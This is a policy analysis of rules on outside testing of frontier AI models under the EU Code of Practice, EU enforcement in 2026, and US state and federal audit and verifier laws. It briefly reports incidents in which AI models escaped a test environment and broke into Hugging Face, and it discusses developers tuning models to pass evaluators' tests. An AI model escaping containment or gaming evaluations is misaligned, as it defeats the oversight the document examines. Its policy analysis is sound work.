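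The Commission applies a more detailed test to experts it appoints to evaluate models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. No single tie automatically disqualifies an expert, but the security firm's work for a competitor would count here, and the Commission would weigh it instead of the developer. Adopting this list could remove much of the Code's vagueness.

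### What the outside tester should get

Appendix 3.4 of the Code lists what a team needs to evaluate a model, and Appendix 3.5 extends the list to independent external evaluators:

- **Access** has to be "adequate". It includes, "as appropriate", the model's reasoning, logits, gradients and activations (the values inside the model as it processes text), and the version with the fewest safeguards.
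- **Information** includes the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that a developer gives the model, as well as relevant training data, test sets and earlier results.
- **Time** has to be long enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what suits most risks and methods.
- **Computing** budgets have to allow for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The developer should also provide engineering support, so that evaluators can find bugs or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

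The 20 days are an example, not a minimum, so a developer that allows ten can argue that its model or the test is unusual. Even 20 days may not be enough against a patient attacker. The phrase "as appropriate" gives developers similar discretion over access. One developer could provide gradients and a helpful-only model while another provides a chat window and the model's reasoning, and both could call that access adequate.

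The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Outside evaluators must test for each risk unless an exemption applies. Evaluators must also try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as likely misusers would.

An outside evaluation under the Code need not be red-teaming. Samwald and colleagues list red-teaming as one possible method, alongside question-and-answer sets, benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people. Elsewhere the Code requires evaluations to check safeguards "under adversarial pressure", but it doesn't clearly assign that job to outsiders. A developer could plausibly have its own staff attack the filters while an outside firm tests how well the model answers questions about viruses. That would satisfy Article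 55, which requires adversarial testing but doesn't specify who must do it.

The strictest rule in Appendix 3.5 bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of test runs without the evaluator's express permission. Without this rule, a developer could read an evaluator's secret questions about, for example, disabling industrial control systems, and train the model to refuse exactly those questions. The model would then do well in the next test without being any safer against someone who asked differently.

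### How a developer can lawfully have no outside test

Appendix 3.5 exempts a developer from using an outside evaluator if its model is "similarly safe or safer", or if the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one.

For the first exemption, the developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk, and there must be no known difference that would make it more dangerous. This is mostly sensible. If a company releases a cheaper model that is worse at hacking than an earlier flagship, a full outside test of its hacking skills would waste scarce experts' time.

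The weak point is the choice of reference model. Any model on the market before the Code's publication can serve, as long as the developer knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. No outsider needs to have tested it. This matters more for the many smaller models that companies release alongside their flagships than for new flagships, which by late 2026 score far above anything from mid-2025.

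The second exemption could apply to a flagship model. Suppose a developer plans to launch in June and opens a public call for cyber evaluators in March, for the 20 business days that the Code suggests. Four teams apply, but one lacks the security protocols to handle a helpful-only model, another gets most of its income from the developer, a third refuses the confidentiality agreement, and the fourth is busy until July. The developer tells the AI Office that it found no suitable evaluators, allows for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and launches in June.

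The Code does not require the developer to wait a month for the fourth team. It also does not specify how much extra caution a missing test calls for, so the developer could widen its safety margin slightly and reach the same decision. Once the AI Office has received the report on this model, the model can itself become a safe reference. A later model that is no more capable can then skip outside testing by comparison with it, so no outside evaluator would have tested either model.

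The AI Office has grounds to object to a sham search. The developer has to justify its use of the exemption in its report, the search has to be "early", and signatories accept that the Code should be read in light of its purpose. A call with impossible conditions, or one that opened three weeks before launch, would be hard to defend. But the developer doesn't need the AI Office's permission to launch, so the Office would be objecting after the fact.

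The Code requires the full assessment, with its outside evaluators, at least before a model goes on the market, so models that a company keeps for its own use may never undergo it. During development the company must run lighter checks, which don't have to meet the standards for outside evaluation.

### Outside testing after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code also requires developers to let outsiders test a model already on the market, unless it is "similarly safe or safer". The terms differ from those for testing before release.

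| | Before release (Appendix 3.5) | After release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The developer appoints evaluators who meet the qualification criteria | Evaluators apply, and the developer chooses by criteria that it has published |
| Access | Reasoning and the least-safeguarded version "as appropriate" | Free access to the most capable public version, its reasoning if available, and the least-safeguarded version |
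| Time | At least 20 business days, as an example | No figure |
| Test records | No storage or analysis without permission | Use only to assess and reduce systemic risk; no training on them without permission |
| Publication | No time limit on the developer's objections | The developer can delay publication by at most 30 business days, with exceptions |
| Retaliation | No specific rule | No legal or technical retaliation if the evaluator meets five conditions |

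Evaluators who test a model after release have a clearer claim to the helpful-only version than those who test before release, and a much clearer right to publish. To be protected, they must meet five reasonable conditions: they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use findings as a threat, and they must follow the developer's disclosure procedure. The protections seem to cover only evaluators whom the developer has accepted, not uninvited researchers.

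Testers who see the model before launch, while it can still be stopped, therefore have a weaker right to publish their findings. Developers have some reason to restrict them, since an unreleased model is a trade secret and a published flaw may not yet be fixed. But these reasons weaken once the model is on sale, and the Code could have applied the 30-day limit to pre-release findings from that date.

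### Who reads the findings

The AI Office receives the fullest account of outside evaluations. Developers must send it a Model Report by the time they launch a model, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. Under Measure 7.4, the Model Report must include any available reports from outside evaluators. It must also describe the access and resources the evaluators had, unless the developer arranges for them to send this description to the AI Office themselves. That option is valuable because it lets evaluators tell the regulator directly about limits on their work, such as having only four days and no access to the model's reasoning.

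The developer has to explain whether and how the evaluators' input affected its decision to release the model, but it doesn't have to follow their advice. It has to attach the evaluators' reports only if they exist, so if the evaluators gave their findings in a video call and wrote nothing down, the developer has no report to attach.

The AI Office may also receive the findings late. If it believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can delay the full report by up to 15 business days and send an interim version. The interim version must give the reasons for releasing the model but doesn't have to include the outside reports, so the AI Office might not see them until three weeks after the release.

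Measure 7.4 lets evaluators "maintain control over the publication of their findings". This limits what the developer may pass on, but it doesn't give evaluators a right to publish, and they remain bound by the confidentiality agreements they sign to qualify.

The public gets less information. Under Measure 10.2, developers publish summaries of their Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and they can skip the summary for a similarly safe model. The summary needs only a high-level description of the results and safeguards, so a developer could write that it had assessed cyber risks and found them acceptable without mentioning that its outside evaluators had asked for another month of testing.

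### How the wording changed

The first draft, from November 2024, was shorter and blunter. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models* quotes its central promise that signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The draft named the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as possible testers and said the testing could include a review of the company's own evidence. The Decoder pointed out that the Act itself had no such requirement and wondered whether the AI Office had the expertise to test the most complex models.

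*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 responses on the first draft and 336 on the second. The third draft had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, which were cut to ten in the final version. The drafters dropped the numerical performance indicators from the third draft and asked companies to take "safe originator models" into account when analysing risks. These were apparently a forerunner of the final Code's safe reference models.

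The final text is more precise than the first draft about what testers need. It replaces "sufficient" testing with a list of access, information, time and computing, and it defines "independent". But the duty itself is weaker, because Appendix 3.5 no longer names the AI Office as a possible tester and a developer without an outside test can now cite written exemptions. On balance the change seems worthwhile for flagship models, because a vague promise of "sufficient" testing would have been very hard to enforce. It is less beneficial for smaller models, which the exemptions will often remove from outside testing completely.

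### What the companies object to

Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned about requirements that could slow approvals or expose trade secrets. Neither singled out external testing, but both complaints apply to it. Requiring external testing goes beyond the Act, which allows purely internal testing. Four weeks of outside work can also delay a launch, and a thorough tester sees commercially valuable information.

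Charnock and colleagues examine the security objection. An evaluator who can retrain a model and study its filters learns how to get past them, and a leak would give attackers that knowledge. Evaluators who work for several developers could also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. The paper's remedies come from other industries: accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, reading rooms on the company's premises, and records of who connected to which server and what they did. The Code adds background checks for anyone who might get access to an unreleased model's weights.

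Keeping records of what testers do is hard to reconcile with the Code's ban on storing test runs. A developer that can't see an evaluator's questions can't easily tell whether the evaluator is running a cyber test on a helpful-only model or using it to plan a real attack. The two sides could agree to log connections, times and volumes but not content, or the evaluator could permit limited monitoring. Either arrangement would work better if the parties agreed on it before the test, but the Code leaves them to negotiate it.

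Companies also object that all of this takes up the time of skilled engineers, who have to set up the access and the safeguards, usually in the busy weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with evaluators and adopting shared standards, so that each test doesn't start with a new negotiation. They add that companies often choose outside assessment without any legal duty, which may mean that the benefits outweigh the burden. This is weak evidence, because those companies also chose the terms, and a week of black-box access is much less of a burden than a month with the model's internals.

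### Making "adequate access" concrete

A developer and an evaluator can read Appendix 3.4 in good faith and disagree about what it requires. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to settle such disagreements. They define the levels by three separate aspects of an evaluation: what testers can do with the model, what they know about it, and how long they have.

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. It allows a basic check for vulnerabilities and might suit a minor update or a model with low systemic risk.
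- **AL2** is grey-box access, meaning a limited view of internals such as logits or activations, with substantial information. It might suit a release with a significant jump in capability.
- **AL3** is white-box access, including gradients and the ability to retrain the model, with comprehensive information. It might suit a step-change in capability, or a case where the decision to release depends on the result.

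These levels describe a tester's access, unlike the similarly named AAL levels of Brundage and colleagues, which describe how much trust an audit deserves. If a developer reported that it gave an evaluator AL2 access for 15 business days, readers could compare that with what another company gave, which they can't do if the developer reports only "adequate access."

Under the Code's glossary, an "appropriate" measure can follow best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to current best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to the more innovative option. The glossary defines "best practice" as what the providers of these models accept as best, so black-box access would qualify if they all gave outsiders nothing more.

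The Code's opening recitals point to a higher standard, because signatories recognise in them that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. If the matching is right, AL2 should be the normal level for a new flagship, and a developer that offered only AL1 should have to explain why. This is an interpretation of the text, not settled law. The levels have no legal force, and Charnock and colleagues expect the standards behind them to change.

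### Enforcement in late 2026

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers the Commission gained on 2 August 2026. The Commission can request documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* notes that the requests came only weeks after incidents at several large AI laboratories. These included the escapes by Anthropic's Claude that helped prompt the Accord's clause on hacking,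 and a break-in by OpenAI's models at the model-hosting platform Hugging Face.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. The companies' answers about external evaluation matter for the Code because they could show for the first time which evaluators signatories treat as independent and what access those evaluators get. In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how they had changed their risk assessments after the incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

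In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

Legal experts doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission argues that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

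Even a successful case about the escapes might not clarify the rules on outside testers. To clarify them, the Commission would have to challenge a developer's choice of evaluator or its use of an exemption, and it would need more information than the developer's own report provides. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, made a similar point in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They wrote that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations.

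The Commission has the legal means to do so. Under the July 2026 regulation, it can appoint its own experts and demand access to a model's weights and source code. It can ask for all the access the company's employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. It can also order the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the experts are doing. The developer can object to an expert but doesn't choose one. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

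The AI Office needs staff and experts to use these powers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who will help with model testing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

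## American statutes and bills on audits and licensed verifiers

Under the EU Code, a developer that looks for an outside evaluator but fails to appoint one can launch anyway. Illinois has no such exemption, and from 2028 it will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. That auditor checks whether the company follows the law and doesn't have to test a model. In California and Connecticut, the state decides who is fit to verify AI systems, but developers don't have to use these verifiers. Some proposals in Congress would both require assessments and license the assessors.

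### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, passed the state senate 52–5 and the house 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

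The Act deals with "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

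Each large developer must publish a safety framework that includes its approach to "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and its measures against them. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The Act sets no minimum for outside involvement, so a company could write in its framework that it consults outside experts where useful, and then report that none took part in its latest release.

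The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which include that the company follow its own framework. If a framework promises an outside team four weeks with every new model and the team gets four days, the company has broken the law, and the auditor should report it. A company that made no specific promise would pass. This gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague, though a company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

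### Competence and financial interest

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Illinois rule as requiring auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent", but the Act's wording is less demanding.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had once hired two former AI researchers for a short project could argue that it qualifies. No state body approves auditors in advance, so the developer is the first to judge whether an auditor is competent. The audit must also be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". This is a weaker constraint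 than it would be in financial accounting, because standards for AI audits are still being written.

The Illinois Act forbids an audit if either side "has a financial interest in the other party". That rules out an audit firm that owns shares in the developer, or one in which the developer has invested. The Act doesn't define the phrase, but it expressly lets the developer pay the auditor, so ordinary fees can hardly count as a financial interest. A security firm that earned 70 per cent of its income from one developer would fail the EU Code's ban on financial dependence, but it could probably audit that developer under the Illinois Act.

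The Act also has no rule about auditors selling other services to their clients, so a firm could help design a company's controls and later audit them. It does forbid fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor's report must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. Readers should be able to find out if the lead auditor holds shares in the developer, for example, because a conflict of interest would be hard to withhold as a trade secret.

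### What the auditor, the state and the public see

The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions make sense for trade secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes on several months of incident logs will struggle to support a finding.

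"Materials" most naturally means documents and records. An auditor could argue that the model itself is reasonably necessary, but the Act doesn't mention access to models or interviews with staff, and it has no procedure for settling disputes about access. Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning from a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones that a verifier limited to what the developer chooses to show would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". Kalkar and colleagues would send such disputes to a neutral arbitrator, and they would let a verifier report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result so that a company gains nothing by withholding information.

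The rules on publication are stronger. The auditor's report must state whether the company "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, the state of the company's internal controls, and the methods and information the auditor used. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it and a summary. The company may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The White House Accord imposes no such duty, and under the EU Code the public gets at most the developer's own summary.

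The company sends the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and if they ask for access, it may still redact on the same grounds. The Act exempts unredacted copies held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, which implies that officials will sometimes have them, but it gives officials no express right to demand one. In the EU, the AI Office receives the developer's report with almost nothing removed.

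After a bad audit, the company doesn't have to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework or skips the audit, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit to cost at least about that much, so a company that skipped the first year's audit might pay no more than one that took it seriously, and publicity is probably a greater deterrent than the fine.

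### Whether anyone has to attack the model

Illinois's SB 315 does not require the auditor, or any other outsider, to attack a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites it alongside the EU Code as a legal requirement in which third-party evaluation appears. The Code does require outsiders to evaluate models, with some exemptions. SB 315 requires a company to describe how it uses outside evaluators and to hire an outside auditor, who may never prompt the model. If a company's framework promises external red-teaming, the auditor only has to confirm that the company arranged it, not judge whether it was thorough.

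The Illinois audit could still come to include adversarial testing without any change to the law. If auditors come to regard such testing as part of a competent safety audit, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, the law's reference to "best practices" would cover it. An auditor could also decide that the required assessment of internal controls means trying to defeat some of them. Both possibilities depend on an auditor who wants to do more than the minimum and a client willing to pay for it.

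Timing also limits the audit, which happens once a year regardless of when models are released. A model launched in February might not be covered until the following January, and by then the company may have replaced it several times.

### Disclosure in California and New York

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely tracking California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's amended RAISE Act. The California and New York laws rely on companies assessing their own risks and disclosing how they manage them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). SB 53 requires developers to describe their use of third parties and report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to use any.

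Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says Illinois's annual audit has "no analog in California or New York law". The practical difference between the states may be small, because nearly every company that meets the Illinois thresholds also does business in California and New York, and people there can read the audit report it publishes for Illinois.

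### California licenses the verifier

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems against stated criteria. The idea's main promoter is the non-profit Fathom. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of California's bill on IVOs.

That bill shrank considerably as it moved through the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the earlier versions. In one of them, the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and to look for a lenient certifier.

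The version that became law in September 2026, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, has no such presumption. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone performed an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law also states that developers need not engage an IVO. It mainly gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write rules for designating IVOs and for suspending them for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements, poor documentation or cybersecurity lapses.

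The agency has to consider whether an applicant has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses and reaches its conclusions free of that company's control. This closely follows the EU Code's definition of an independent evaluator, except that the Code also forbids financial dependence. California instead considers whether the IVO ensures that "financial relationships do not impact" its judgement, and lets it take payment at "reasonable market rates" as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This makes the rule more workable, because a verifier with five possible clients will always depend financially on some of them. But it is much harder to check whether money has affected a verifier's judgement than to check what share of its income a client supplies.

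Each IVO must report every year on its methods and changes to its funding. The law doesn't require it to publish its findings about any company.

A companion law, AB 1405, covers auditors more widely. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the state must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and that from then on nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Anyone can report misconduct through the registry, and the agency can remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Under that definition, a group that only attacks models to find their weaknesses wouldn't have to register.

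AB 1405 also became weaker during drafting. An earlier version would have banned auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit, or from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law only forbids them from seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit, and from having any relationship "reasonably expected to impair" their independence. An auditor could therefore apply for a job with a client within days of finishing its audit. The law also exempts licensed accountants from some of the independence rules, on certain conditions, presumably because their profession already has similar ones.

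Together the two laws regulate verifiers, but no developer in California has to hire one. The laws may matter more in Illinois, where a company must find an auditor with "demonstrated competence" and could cite a California designation as proof.

### Connecticut's pilot and Ohio's bill

Connecticut offers developers a modest incentive to volunteer for verification. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), a pilot starting in October 2027 lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). A company that passes verification can use that as evidence if someone sues it for injury or property damage.

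The benefit has narrow limits. Suppose a company gets its model verified for the risk of dangerous medical advice, and a patient who followed the model's advice on dosage is hospitalised and sues. The company can show the court its verification. It couldn't do so if the verification had covered only data privacy, or if the company had acted recklessly, misled the verifier, or ignored a correction the verifier required. If the attorney general brings an enforcement case over the same incident, the verification is inadmissible. The Connecticut business association CBIA objects in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that this is not a true legal safe harbour, and that a voluntary scheme could lead to compulsory verification later.

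Each applicant proposes which harms it will verify against, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it. The department can reject a weak proposal, but it may well approve several with different standards. If one verifier accepts one harmful answer per 1,000 conversations and another accepts one per 10,000, a developer will be tempted to choose the first. The court will then hear only that the model passed, not which standard it met.

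Connecticut can revoke approval if an IVO isn't independent, breaks the rules or has an ineffective or misleading process. It can also revoke approval if a verified model causes the harm the IVO was checking for and this reveals a material flaw in the IVO's methods. Few other professional licences depend so directly on real-world outcomes. The department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts. Few lawsuits over verified models are likely to have reached a judgment by then.

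Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would let the attorney general issue voluntary licences to IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues report that applicants would have to show rigorous methods and independence from the AI industry, not just from the company they assess. That requirement is stricter than California's and could exclude many current evaluators. The state could revoke a licence if the holder's independence were compromised or its methods became obsolete. Revoking licences for obsolete methods makes sense because a two-year-old test may be useless against current models, but officials would need to be able to tell when a method is out of date.

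### The proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the federal proposals. The earliest, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, was a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and that large developers would have to retain them. Developers would therefore choose their own verifiers, but only from those CAISI had licensed.

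If the IVO found a potential hazard, the developer would have to report it or pay $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Kalkar and colleagues add that audits would take place twice a year and that IVOs would be immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This immunity would protect an IVO from a developer angry about a bad report, but it would also protect an IVO that carelessly missed an obvious danger, whose main penalty would be losing its licence.

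According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft included a clause restricting state laws for three years. After criticism, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July with two more sponsors from each party. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

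Under the July bill, the FRONTIER Act, licensed IVOs would assess whether each very large developer's framework, properly followed, is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, according to *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* by Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation. The Illinois auditor doesn't assess this. A company whose framework promised only a few hours of simple prompts before each release could pass in Illinois by keeping that promise, but a verifier under the FRONTIER Act could fail it for promising so little. The bill doesn't prescribe how verifiers should judge adequacy, so a verifier might attack the model or might only read the framework.

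Kalkar and colleagues say these assessments take place every six months, while *HR9925*, a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk, refers to annual third-party audits. According to the summary, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or limit a model found to pose an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who defied the order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million or up to ten years in prison. An inadequate framework alone would not justify such an order.

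Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 Transformer article, compares the revised version with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audit would survive. The revised FRONTIER Act thus preserves more state law than the July text, which supporters had praised only for overriding less than the June draft. It sets no binding federal safety standards, consistent with the July bill's approach of leaving detailed standards out of the statute.

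The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The government could block a release after a bad finding without having to prove an emergency. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so developers couldn't choose a lenient evaluator. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

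| Measure | Who picks the tester | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | The developer, with no state approval | Publication with redactions; the attorney general may sue |
| California SB 813 (law) | The developer, if it wants one | No set consequence; courts may consider the audit |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (law, pilot) | The developer, from up to five approved IVOs | The company must make the corrections the IVO requires, or it can't use its verification in court |
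| Great American AI Act (June draft) | The developer, from IVOs licensed by CAISI | The developer must report hazards; $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The developer, from federally licensed IVOs | The government can suspend a model if the risk is imminent and catastrophic |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | The government decides on approval | The government can refuse the release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government places its own evaluators | The government can block the model |

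### Why license verifiers

The case for licensing begins with the Illinois rule, which does little to ensure that auditors are competent. A developer that wants a quick and friendly audit can hire a firm that has never examined a frontier model, and most readers of the report won't know that the firm lacks this experience. A hospital choosing an AI system is even less able to judge the auditor. A licensing body can check auditors' qualifications once for everyone.

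The state can also revoke a verifier's licence. Fathom argues that the FRONTIER Act would let verifiers compete and improve their methods while the government removes those whose work "does not hold up in the field". King similarly values the bill's flexibility as capabilities and best practices change.

Revocation can also offset a verifier's temptation to please its clients. A verifier might earn $1 million a year from each of four developers, one of which will leave if it gets a bad report. An honest report costs the verifier $1 million, while a lenient one keeps the client but risks the licence, and with it all $4 million. Over one year, honesty is more profitable only if the chance of losing the licence for leniency is above one in four. More generally, that chance has to exceed the client's share of the verifier's income, so for a verifier that gets 70 per cent of its income from one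 developer, it would have to be above 70 per cent.

The argument for revocable licenses is therefore much stronger where verifiers have many clients and regulators often catch bad work. Neither condition is likely to hold soon for the most advanced AI models. Only a handful of companies build them, and a verifier's failure to notice a catastrophic risk may go undetected for years, because catastrophes are rare even when safeguards are poor.

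### Capture, immature methods and narrow risks

Kalkar and colleagues support IVOs in principle but think legislators are acting before anyone has worked out how to design them. They worry most about capture, in which the industry ends up controlling the bodies meant to check it. Qualified evaluators are few, and many share professional networks and ideas about risk with the staff of the companies they examine. They could honestly miss the same dangers the developers miss, even without a financial incentive to do so. Licensing would do little to prevent this, and could make it worse if the state treated experience at a leading AI company as the best sign of competence.

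California's working groups on IVO standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Excluding the engineers would also be risky, because they know the most about how models fail and, as rivals, may at least object to rules written to suit one company. Kalkar and colleagues would rather put certification and dispute settlement in separate bodies, and pay verifiers from a common fund.

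Evaluation methods are also immature. A state can license electricians because people broadly agree on what safe wiring looks like, but evaluators don't yet agree on how long to attack a safeguard before calling it strong, or on how test results carry over to real use. Licensing could make weak methods look officially approved, which may be why California requires its agency to declare that publishing criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system. Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests for evaluators, like those forensic laboratories use, and would limit each finding to the version and use the verifier examined. Connecticut partly follows the second idea by requiring IVOs to reassess a model after any material change.

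This objection seems stronger against permanent licences than against licensing in general. Developers will hire auditors in Illinois from 2028 whether or not the methods are ready, and a provisional licence with strict grounds for revocation would probably be better than letting each developer decide which auditors are competent. But a verifier's approval should carry little weight in court until we know how often verified models cause harm. California's legislature seems to have recognised this when it dropped the presumption of reasonable care.

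Kalkar and colleagues also object that most of these measures cover only catastrophic risk. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are close to those in Illinois. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice about medication to 30 people in separate conversations, the Illinois auditor would have no reason to investigate. The paper argues that employers, hospitals and public agencies need evidence about the systems they use, and that the same model may need independent verification when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

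Some of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI in everyday use, so they would gain from a broader remit. The narrow remit is also defensible, because experts who can test whether a model helps with a biological weapon are scarce, and courts can compensate someone for bad advice or a lost job far more easily than they can remedy a catastrophe. Connecticut's pilot is the main exception to the narrow remit among the enacted measures. It covers personal injury, property damage and privacy, but it is limited to five verifiers, and no developer has to use them.

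## Government institutes as outside testers

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with leading companies. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

### What is public about the agreements

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden and signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

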